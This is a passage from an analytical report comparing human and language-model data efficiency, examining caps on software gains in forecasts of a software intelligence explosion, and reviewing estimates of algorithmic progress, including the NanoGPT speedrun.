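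Byrnes guesses instead that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. He says this rests mainly on his view of how much the brain computes, not on its data efficiency. He also argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could become a competent driver from 18 years of varied virtual experience followed by 30 hours of driving. If one could, he says, companies would have done this already, because it would be far easier than what they do now. The resulting network might be too large for a car's computer, but a company could still demonstrate such a driver in a data centre, and none has.

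The brain's total of roughly 10^24 FLOP, spread over 200 million words, comes to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word, about 12,000 times what Chinchilla used per token. Much of that computation goes to seeing and moving, but the figure is consistent with the claim that data-efficient learners compute more for each example. It doesn't support the claim that they need more computation in total, because the brain's total is within a factor of two of Chinchilla's.

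Current methods get much less from a similar effort. The five-model ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained read about as many tokens as Patel's person and used roughly 10,000 times the compute of a single pass, but the gain only matched training on 3.75 times as much text. Extra compute per example therefore isn't enough on its own. This result favours Byrnes's view that an important algorithm is missing, but doesn't show that the algorithm would run on a single graphics card.

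### Models trained on a child's quantity of words

BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Teams train on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 they may go through the text no more than ten times. The contest doesn't limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so teams can use larger networks and more elaborate training.

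These models do best on grammar. The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and a model is right when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The best scores that Bazin and colleagues found were 81 per cent for a model trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for one trained on 100 million, compared with about 90 per cent for individual people. Children reach adult-like grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Both of the best scores came from the same model design, which combines predicting the next word with filling in hidden ones. It was trained partly on Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model, so it may have benefited from far more than 100 million words.

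In the 2025 contest, some models trained on 100 million words matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on this test, although Llama was trained on trillions of tokens. Most of the extra text seems to help very little with this kind of grammar.

The models do much worse at other things. Charpentier and colleagues report that they fell short of both people and Llama on GLUE, which tests whether a model understands what sentences mean and how they relate. The organisers also considered replacing the extra training on each test with prompts alone, without worked examples, and concluded that models trained on so little text don't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Earlier research had found that the circuits needed for this form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twelve times what a person takes in by adulthood.

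The latest public scores, for the 10-million-word category, are from the leaderboard of 8 September 2026, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Their own model ranked first with an overall score of 42.25, less than half a point ahead of the best entry from another team. That score averages nine measures, including how well a model predicts people's reading times, so it isn't the share of language the model understands. Ten leading entries scored between 36 and 41 per cent on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 37.5. On keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, they scored between 17 and 29 per cent, where guessing would give about 20 if the test still offers five answers, as it did in 2025.

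These contests also test whether children need less data because their data is better. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on transcripts of speech to children. One model design scored the same on BLiMP whether it trained on such transcripts or on Wikipedia. Putting easier material first didn't reliably help either. Within the contest's compute limits, scores in the two main 2025 categories had no strong relationship with the FLOP a team used.

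A child can also choose what to look at or ask about, and a learner that chooses its examples can need far fewer of them, as the earlier threshold problem showed. But children often use this freedom in ways that look wasteful. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives the example of a child who watches the same video hundreds of times.

### The unexplained part of the gap

Much of the 100,000-fold difference is probably due to the breadth of what language models learn. In the earlier example of a billion unrelated facts, reading each one once takes 20 billion tokens, a hundred times what a person takes in by adulthood. If that is about how much a frontier model has to know, two of the five orders of magnitude come from how much it learns rather than how efficiently it learns. Current methods could close roughly one more. Kim and colleagues estimated that ensembles of unlimited size would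 improve data efficiency about 5-fold, and rewriting text with inferred reasoning improved it 1.8-fold, for a total of about 9-fold if the two gains multiply.

That leaves a gap of about two orders of magnitude, and the estimate could easily be off by one in either direction. Some combination of inborn assumptions, sensory experience, choice of examples and a better learning algorithm has to explain this gap, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes. If inborn assumptions and sensory experience account for most of it, a text-only model may never learn from as little data as people do, however good its algorithm. But if the main cause is a better algorithm, researchers could in principle find it and train models on far less text.

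People show only that human-level data efficiency is possible for a learner with similar advantages and similarly limited knowledge. A model that must know a billion unrelated facts can't learn them from 200 million words. Reading each fact once would take 20 billion tokens, 750 to 2,000 times fewer than the 15 to 40 trillion in today's corpora. Achieving that saving, about three orders of magnitude, would require an algorithm that learns a fact from a single reading.

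## Limits on software gains in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI software progress usually start from the efficiency of human learning and guess how much more efficient software could become. Their caps on software improvement range from 2 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The cap matters most in models where AI systems do the research that improves AI, because some of these models predict infinite progress without a cap.

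### Why a forecast needs a cap

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a period in which automated researchers improve AI software very quickly, since they don't have to wait for new chips. Davidson and Houlden model this with a rule from growth economics. They measure software by how many copies of an AI researcher a fixed stock of chips can run, and convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of copies.

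Because AI does the research, twice as much software means twice as much research labour. That speeds up progress by a factor of 2^p. The number p is well below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and also need chips for experiments. Improvements also get harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β each time software doubles. The model uses r = p/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling time then follows from the one before:

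next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and every doubling is shorter than the last. The paper's middle estimates are p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, which make each doubling 3.4 per cent shorter than the one before. Doubling times that keep shrinking by the same percentage add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many of them. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that automated researchers would at first make this eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 11 months. With r = 3.6, the top of their range, they would fit into less than three months.

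A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so software gains on those chips can't continue forever. A forecaster has to decide where software stops improving and how progress slows on the way there.

### Earlier caps

Cotra's (2020) forecast of transformative AI, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, didn't include AI speeding up its own development, so progress in her model couldn't accelerate to infinity. She still limited how far better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, with a separate limit for each of her six anchors. The previous sections described the lifetime and evolution anchors. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and the other three assume training tasks of different lengths, from seconds to years.

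| Anchor | Years for the compute needed to halve | Maximum reduction | Years to reach the maximum at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 OOMs | 23 |
| Short tasks | 3 | 2 OOMs | 20 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 OOMs | 30 |
| Medium tasks | 2 | 3 OOMs | 20 |
| Long tasks | 2 | 4 OOMs | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 OOMs | 33 |

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She took her rates of progress from earlier measurements, mostly in image recognition, and used her judgement to lower them.

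Cotra's rates proved much too slow for language models. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her figure of about 30 per cent a year with a later estimate of 200 per cent, a threefold annual gain. At that pace, 2 OOMs take just over four years, so progress from 2020 would have reached the lifetime anchor's cap in 2024. This doesn't show that the cap was wrong, because the later estimate isn't for transformative AI, and Cotra had warned that progress on narrow benchmarks might overstate progress towards it. But the cap is a weak guide to the long run, because a few years of ordinary progress might exhaust it.

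Forethought's March 2025 note assumes that GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, would take 10^29 FLOP to train, 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than a human lifetime of learning. Adding Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning gives 9 to 15 OOMs of possible software gains over GPT-6, with a midpoint of 12. The note also estimates about 6 OOMs from better chip technology and 5 from making more chips with energy captured on Earth, so software has the most room of the three.

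Cotra's limit of 2 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and Forethought's 12 differ less than they seem to, because they partly measure different things. Cotra's is a limit on how far the compute needed for a given capability can fall, while the 4 to 10 OOMs that Forethought places beyond human learning efficiency describe how much more capability the same compute could produce.

### The seven factors beyond human learning

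Davidson and Houlden start from an AI system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest developer could afford by 2030. They estimate a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between this system and human learning, also assuming that the system does as much research per FLOP as a human expert's brain.

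Seven factors make up the distance beyond human learning.

| Factor | Gain | OOMs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more data for each synapse | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | A calculation from the Chinchilla scaling law |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | An estimate of study hours |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Judgement |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Known constraints, but a guessed effect |
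| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | A rough conversion of IQ points into compute |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Judgement |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Judgement |

The low ends multiply to about 7,300 (3.9 OOMs) and the high ends to 9 × 10^13 (just under 14 OOMs). Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 OOMs because 14 seemed extremely high and they may have counted some gains twice. An early version gave the sum as 12 OOMs, which was corrected after a reader added up the factors again.

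Some gains are probably counted twice. More data, more relevant data and better data all increase the useful information that reaches the learner. Unlike a transformer, the brain can't use one set of weights in several places, which could count either as a physical constraint or as a weakness of its algorithm. Overlap should lower the bottom of the range as well as the top, but the bottom remains at 4.

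Adding the high ends also assumes that every factor reaches its maximum. If the factors are instead independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, the total has a 90% chance of lying between about 7 and 11 OOMs. So a top of 10 is reasonable if the individual ranges are right, and a bottom of 4 is rather low.

The largest factor, the brain's shortage of data relative to its synapses, is the only one supported by a calculation. At one data point a second for 30 years, the brain receives about 10^9 data points for its 10^14 synapses, far below Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a transformer with the brain's proportions would use 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute than a well-proportioned one with the same loss. Using the corrected constants and the 6ND rule gives about 4.6.

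However, the same formula implies that the well-proportioned model would have about 330 million parameters and be trained on 7 billion tokens. No language model of that size comes close to an adult's abilities, so the formula can't be a good description of how the brain learns. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a quite different scaling law, but still think it very plausible that people die too young to make full use of their synapses. If the brain's proportions suit how it learns, this factor could be close to zero, and the other six would total 3 to 9 OOMs.

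The support for the remaining factors is thinner. The gain from relevant data is based on an expert studying for at most eight hours a day, partly on unrelated subjects. The gain from human variation uses a rough estimate that doubling a person's learning compute adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to a tenfold increase in that compute. The physical differences the paper lists between brains and artificial networks are real, but how much they matter is a guess. Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse can adjust only to what happens nearby, while gradient descent corrects every parameter in a network at once.

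Most of the total has little to do with learning algorithms. The three data factors account for 2 to 8.5 OOMs and coordination for 0.5 to 1, which leaves 1.5 to 4.5 for better learning algorithms in the narrow sense. Davidson and Houlden's cap is far higher than a cap on learning algorithms alone would be, because they define software to include data, fine-tuning and the programs built around a model. They even count the possibility that AI could write knowledge straight into a program, which would only move the work out of training.

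### Falling returns near the limit

To prevent software from improving without limit, Davidson and Houlden lower r by an equal amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating much earlier, when r falls to 1. If r starts at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, or after about 1.8 OOMs if the limit is 11 OOMs away, the middle of their range. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but progress remains much faster than today's for some time.

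The table applies their published steps to three limits and uses their middle estimates for everything else. They treat one order of magnitude as a year of progress at recent rates, and a year as four doublings.

| Distance to the limit | Doublings to the limit | Doublings before progress starts to slow | Fastest pace, relative to the start | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 24 | 4 | 1.09 | 19 |
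| 11 OOMs | 44 | 7.3 | 1.16 | 26 |
| 16 OOMs | 64 | 10.7 | 1.24 | 31 |

Raising the limit from 6 orders of magnitude to 16 increases the first year's progress by only about 60 per cent. In the middle case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback adds at most 16 per cent. The 26 doublings equal six and a half years of software progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so they would count this as a little over three years of overall progress.

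The distance to the limit matters far more when r is high. With r = 3.6, progress accelerates for 72 per cent of that distance. Its peak pace is about 7 times the starting pace if the limit is 6 OOMs away, 31 times if it is 11 OOMs away and 140 times if it is 16 OOMs away.

The published simulations, which draw every parameter at random from its range, show the same pattern. They give a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. Raising the upper limit from 10 to 16 OOMs beyond human learning barely changes the chance of three years but adds about ten percentage points to the chance of ten. It also raises the chance of fifteen years of progress in four months from about zero to about 10 per cent.

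### A problem with the units

The table's conversion to doublings doesn't fit these published results. Ten years of overall progress equal 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings at four a year. A limit of 16 years of software progress allows only 64 doublings, so no simulation could reach ten years of overall progress, yet 18 per cent of them do.

This is probably because the four doublings a year refer to effective compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate elsewhere that doubling training efficiency counts as about two doublings of software, because it gives a developer better systems as well as cheaper ones. That makes eight software doublings a year. In the middle case, the limit would then be 88 doublings away, and software would double about 35 times in the first year. Progress would start to slow after about 15 doublings, which is still a sixth of the way to the limit, or 1.8 OOMs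 of effective compute.

### How the cap affects r

The simulations draw r and the distance to the limit independently, but the paper's estimate of r depends on that distance. The estimate starts from Epoch AI's finding that the training efficiency of computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Several adjustments for language models and for fixed hardware bring the figure to 1.7. Davidson and Houlden then assume that software improves by 3 OOMs by 2030 and that the limit is 10 OOMs away, so r falls by 0.17 per OOM. This lowers r to 1.2.

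By 2030, r would be 0.85 if the limit were 6 orders of magnitude away at the start of that calculation, and about 1.4 if it were 16 away. With r at 0.85, progress would slow down from the first day of full automation. A low limit therefore reduces the predicted progress more than it does in the simulations.

The equal steps are also an assumption, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall steeply while the limit is still far off, for instance if the remaining improvements required enormous experiments. Or r might stay at 1.2 until the last OOM, in which case software would cover ten of the eleven OOMs in about eight months and the pace would quadruple over that time.

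Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM) of algorithmic progress. Software could keep improving slowly long after the rapid phase ends, so their estimate is compatible with a limit 11 OOMs away. It is also fairly close to Davidson and Houlden's middle case, in which progress accelerates for 1.8 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to last for at least several OOMs, which in that case must include the period when progress is fast but slowing.

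Converting any of these orders of magnitude into ability requires another guess. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, estimates that six orders of magnitude more effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. Davidson and Houlden reckon that each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

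### Whether missing data stops progress first

Software could also stop improving long before it reaches any of these limits. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields, because AI developers lack the data. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and most kinds of work have left no record to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about negotiation and management, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

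A more data-efficient algorithm doesn't help if no relevant data exist. Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Automated researchers could write a test of how well a system would run for president, but without voters they couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a better candidate. Scores can mislead even in coding. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. Some information, such as what customers will choose when a new product appears, doesn't exist until someone acts. Reed concludes that developers will have to deploy AI widely in the economy to get the data they need.

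Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published four months later, answers this kind of objection. It agrees that trained networks generalise poorly, but argues that learning algorithms generalise well. The method behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images, audio and robot control. People can do string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savannah. Automated researchers could therefore develop a data-efficient learner on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few real ones, and then teach it each job with as much data as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the learner would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

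Recordings like these would answer much of Reed's objection for jobs that people already do. They help less with his doubt that researchers can identify the best learner without a varied set of real problems. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that success on digital tasks guarantees nothing about other tasks, so the case depends on evidence that learners transfer in practice. Forethought's examples are good evidence that a design can work in many fields, but only the human brain shows that data efficiency transfers too, because AlphaZero and the transformer had plenty of data in each new field.

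Reed's point about information that doesn't exist yet holds for any algorithm, for the same reason that no learner can guess an unlisted telephone number. Forethought accepts that AI will need real-world data and mainly disputes how long it will take to collect. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion, but admits that companies might refuse to share their records.

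Forethought also expects data problems to slow the explosion itself. Developers now improve their training data largely by paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples from scratch, which is harder. AI also learned today's research methods from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs, and nothing comparable will exist for a method it has just invented. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that progress would still accelerate, because the problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion.

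In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling every doubling time leaves the ratio between successive ones unchanged. In the middle row of the table, software would then double about 17 times in the first year instead of 26. But the slowdown may not lengthen every doubling time by the same proportion. If good data get steadily harder to produce as AI moves further above human level, β rises and r falls. With the middle estimates, a rise in β from 0.25 to 0.3 is enough to lower r to 1, at which point progress doesn't accelerate.

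Forethought takes a different obstacle more seriously. Some algorithms show their advantage only when developers train larger models, and the number of chips is fixed during a software explosion. If progress were half as fast without growing compute, r would halve, and Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent acceleration. Davidson and Houlden already cut r by nearly this much, from 3 to 1.7, to account for the fixed scale of hardware. Halving their estimate of 1.2 again would probably count the same problem twice.

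Reed and Forethought both think that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. This affects the caps directly, because some of the progress that Davidson and Houlden project forward would then have come from approaching the best data people can supply, which can happen only once. Their upper figure for better teaching material, 2.5 OOMs, also assumes that AI can produce demonstrations much better than a human expert could give.

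## Whether measured efficiency gains are levelling off

No published measurement shows algorithmic progress levelling off, but the measurements are so imprecise that a slowdown could go unnoticed for years. Even a steady trend would give little idea of how far away a limit is.

If algorithms were close to a theoretical limit, the compute needed to reach a fixed target would fall by ever smaller percentages, and each halving would take more research than the last. Methods that started from different ideas would also end up needing about the same compute, since none could go below the minimum. But gains also shrink when researchers lose interest in a target, and methods can converge because researchers copy the same design.

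### Estimates of the yearly rate

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, or about threefold a year. Epoch AI's review of such estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the annual figure a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. The statistical model behind the estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Some have better algorithms and data than others, and if they also have more compute, the model can't separate the effect of their software from that of their compute. According to a 2025 critique by Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten.

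Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead measured catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. His median result is a 16-fold reduction a year and his overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI warns that this method relies on only a handful of models at each level. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

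Ho and colleagues based their sixfold estimate on three Llama families, whose separate estimates are fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold. Epoch AI's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. That guess includes post-training, the further training that follows a model's general training on text.

These ranges are too wide to reveal a slowdown. If the true rate had dropped from tenfold a year to threefold, both rates would still lie inside every interval above. Agreement between estimates doesn't help much either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that they measure quite different things. Two concern training compute and the third the cost of running models.

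Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in how fast the best models' capabilities were improving. Scores rose by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This points away from a plateau, but it is weak evidence that efficiency gains are accelerating, because the method detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none, and because capability also rises with compute.

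### What the known inventions add up to

In ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured the effect. The parts included the optimiser, the rule that turns corrections into parameter updates. Most of the newer versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. If the separate gains, including that of replacing the LSTM, multiplied together, they would total 21.7-fold, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold.

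Some inventions were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs improve efficiency about twofold, better data up to threefold and better tokenisers about 1.6-fold. With these included, the total gain at small scale is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team attributes most of the remainder to methods whose advantage grows with scale. They fitted the part of the loss above the floor as a power of compute and got an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the transformer's compute saving therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the saving by 1.9, even without new inventions.

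At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as a typical budget for 2023, the fitted curves imply a 352-fold saving from the switch to the transformer. Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Together they give a saving of about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate.

This reconstruction is sensitive to its assumptions. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, puts the estimated total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI also acknowledges that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers. The finding that the smaller inventions add little at small scale is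 much better supported than the explanation for the rest of the gain.

### Progress when compute stays fixed

If most of the measured saving depends on growing training budgets, progress should slow when budgets stop growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a 155-fold saving with training fixed at 10^18 FLOP, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months instead of every 7. It attributes nearly all of that saving to the switch to the transformer. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, spreads the same saving over a longer period, 2012 to 2023, and gets 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Gundlach and colleagues think the saving at 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

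The 22,000-fold saving is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer with fixed hardware could still gain. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the saving from adopting the transformer would have been less than tenfold and would not have grown in later years.

But this doesn't necessarily mean that the ceiling at fixed hardware is low. Forethought argues that more compute may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so a developer with a fixed but very large supply might find savings that no small experiment can detect. Finding them would take large test runs, though, which would compete for the same chips. Other savings shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training text helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

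Data account for much of the progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Patel and Han combined seven model recipes with seven collections of web text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the trained models on ten fairly easy tests. At about 10^19 FLOP of training, the 2025 recipe cut the compute needed 3.7-fold compared with the 2019 recipe, and the 2025 text cut it 12-fold compared with the 2019 text. Using both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give.

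Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same fixed stock of web pages, so this gain must eventually run out. Patel and Han suspect that selection already matters less for large models, which have the capacity for lower-quality text. They didn't test model-written text, which might extend the stock.

### A fixed target: the NanoGPT speedrun

Saturation is easier to look for when the target never changes. The best public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition whose rules and early results appear in Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Contestants race to train a language model from scratch on eight H100 processors to a loss of 3.28 nats on a standard collection of web text. They can change the model and the training method but not the stream of tokens, and they must show with repeated runs that the average loss meets the target. The starting time was 45 minutes,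 set by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2.

The table combines Jordan's list with later results from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Wang (2026).

| Date | Record, in minutes | Speed-up since the row above | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | | |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | 2.0 times | 4½ months |
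| 3 November 2024 | 10.8 | 2.1 times | 3 weeks |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 2.1 times | 2 weeks |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | 1.7 times | 2 months |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 2.1 times | 14 months |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | 1.1 times | 3 months |

Gains per record have shrunk. From the first record to the twentieth, each new record cut the time by about 13 per cent on average. From the twenty-first to the seventy-seventh, set in March 2026, the average cut was 1.3 per cent.

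METR's analysis suggests that this slowdown reflects the end of a catch-up with published research rather than saturation. METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a speed-up of 6.7 times, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the competition for 1.6. Most of the first twenty records applied methods that other researchers had already published. Only one was a new invention, compared with a third of the later records. It was the Muon optimiser, which developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have since adopted.

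The competition's record has also plateaued before, staying near three minutes from January to July 2025, and then fell by a fifth. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes, none of which saved more than about four seconds. Some of the remaining room for improvement came from mistakes. METR describes how an AI system found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which human contestants had missed for months.

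Most of the speed-up came from doing less computation. By early 2025 contestants had cut the training text 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, and the training time 15-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that faster code and better use of the chips sped up training only about 1.1-fold over the whole competition. It treats the roughly 30-fold gain as the result of seven years of research since GPT-2, an average of 1.61-fold a year.

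That rate is almost identical to the 1.58 and 1.57 above, but the three figures cover different things. The speedrun holds the data fixed, the 1.57 includes gains from better data, and the 1.58 includes the gain from switching from the LSTM. For 2019 to 2023, the post finds that the ablations predict a 2.85-fold saving, while the speedrun implies 6.8-fold. The ablations may have missed useful inventions, or contestants may have found tricks that work only at this size.

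Some of the tricks carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version of the code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on one test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's method. This 2.5-fold cost reduction is somewhat smaller than the 3.4- to 3.8-fold speed-up on the small model at that date.

If anything, the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 has been falling faster. OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's 2024 version cost $672, according to the same post. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat the original for about $73, according to his announcement quoted in Willison (2026). The cost therefore fell about 2.3-fold a year up to 2024 and at least threefold a year afterwards. Better hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten in the first period, so software gains accelerated more than these figures suggest.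 The comparison is rough because Karpathy used different tests for a match in 2024 and 2026.

### How much effort each gain takes

If each gain took more research effort, that would be a clearer warning of a ceiling than shrinking gains, but hardly anyone records effort. The speedrun's list contains only successes, and METR notes that contestants don't publish their failed attempts.

Automated research gives some evidence of whether gains are levelling off, because computers log the work. In a Prime Intellect experiment, AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in an optimiser version of the speedrun, using 14,000 hours on H200 processors. They reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2 per cent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep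 improving. One would expect this if known ideas were nearly used up at this scale, but it is little evidence about untried ideas.

In June 2026, another automated system, from the company Recursive Superintelligence, cut the record time in the main speedrun by 3 per cent, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

Anthropic has reported much larger gains. According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, the company reported in 2026 that its Claude model can make training code run about 52 times as fast, up from about 3 times on the same task in May 2025. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself. The test starts from unoptimised code, so a model can score highly by applying standard techniques that a skilled engineer would know. The rise from 3 to 52 therefore measures how much better the models have become at using known methods. The speedrun gains are a few per cent instead of 50-fold,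 probably because competitors have already worked on that code for two years and left much less to find.

If the Anthropic task had a ceiling, successively stronger models would all stop at about the same speed-up. That ceiling would apply only to one piece of code on one machine.

### Why a steady trend hides the distance

Suppose the compute needed for a task is an unavoidable minimum plus an excess that falls threefold every year. The table starts with an excess of 1,000 times the minimum.

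| Year | Compute, as a multiple of the minimum | Saving over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | |
| 1 | 334 | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 112 | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 38 | 2.9 times |
| 4 | 13 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.6 times |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.2 times |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.6 times |

After four years, the yearly saving has hardly changed, although only a further 13-fold reduction is possible. If the minimum were a million times lower, the measurements up to then would look almost the same. Estimates with ranges as wide as 1.5 to 64 are too imprecise to show the difference, and could easily miss the slowdown in years 5 and 6 as well. Past rates are therefore compatible with a ceiling one order of magnitude away and with one 6 to 16 orders away, as Davidson and Houlden guess. The steady doubling in the Densing Law also doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

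Real progress might slow more gradually, which would give an earlier warning, but growing research effort can hide such a slowdown. If efficiency doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of total research effort, and effort doubles once a year, efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year. If returns then fall by half while effort starts doubling twice a year, the yearly rate stays the same. The slowdown would become visible only when effort grew more slowly.

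Depending on the baseline, growing compute can make algorithms appear to keep improving after progress has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to the same design. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the design saves a constant factor of two in compute, so there is no progress from one model to the next. Compared with an LSTM, the saving grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale.
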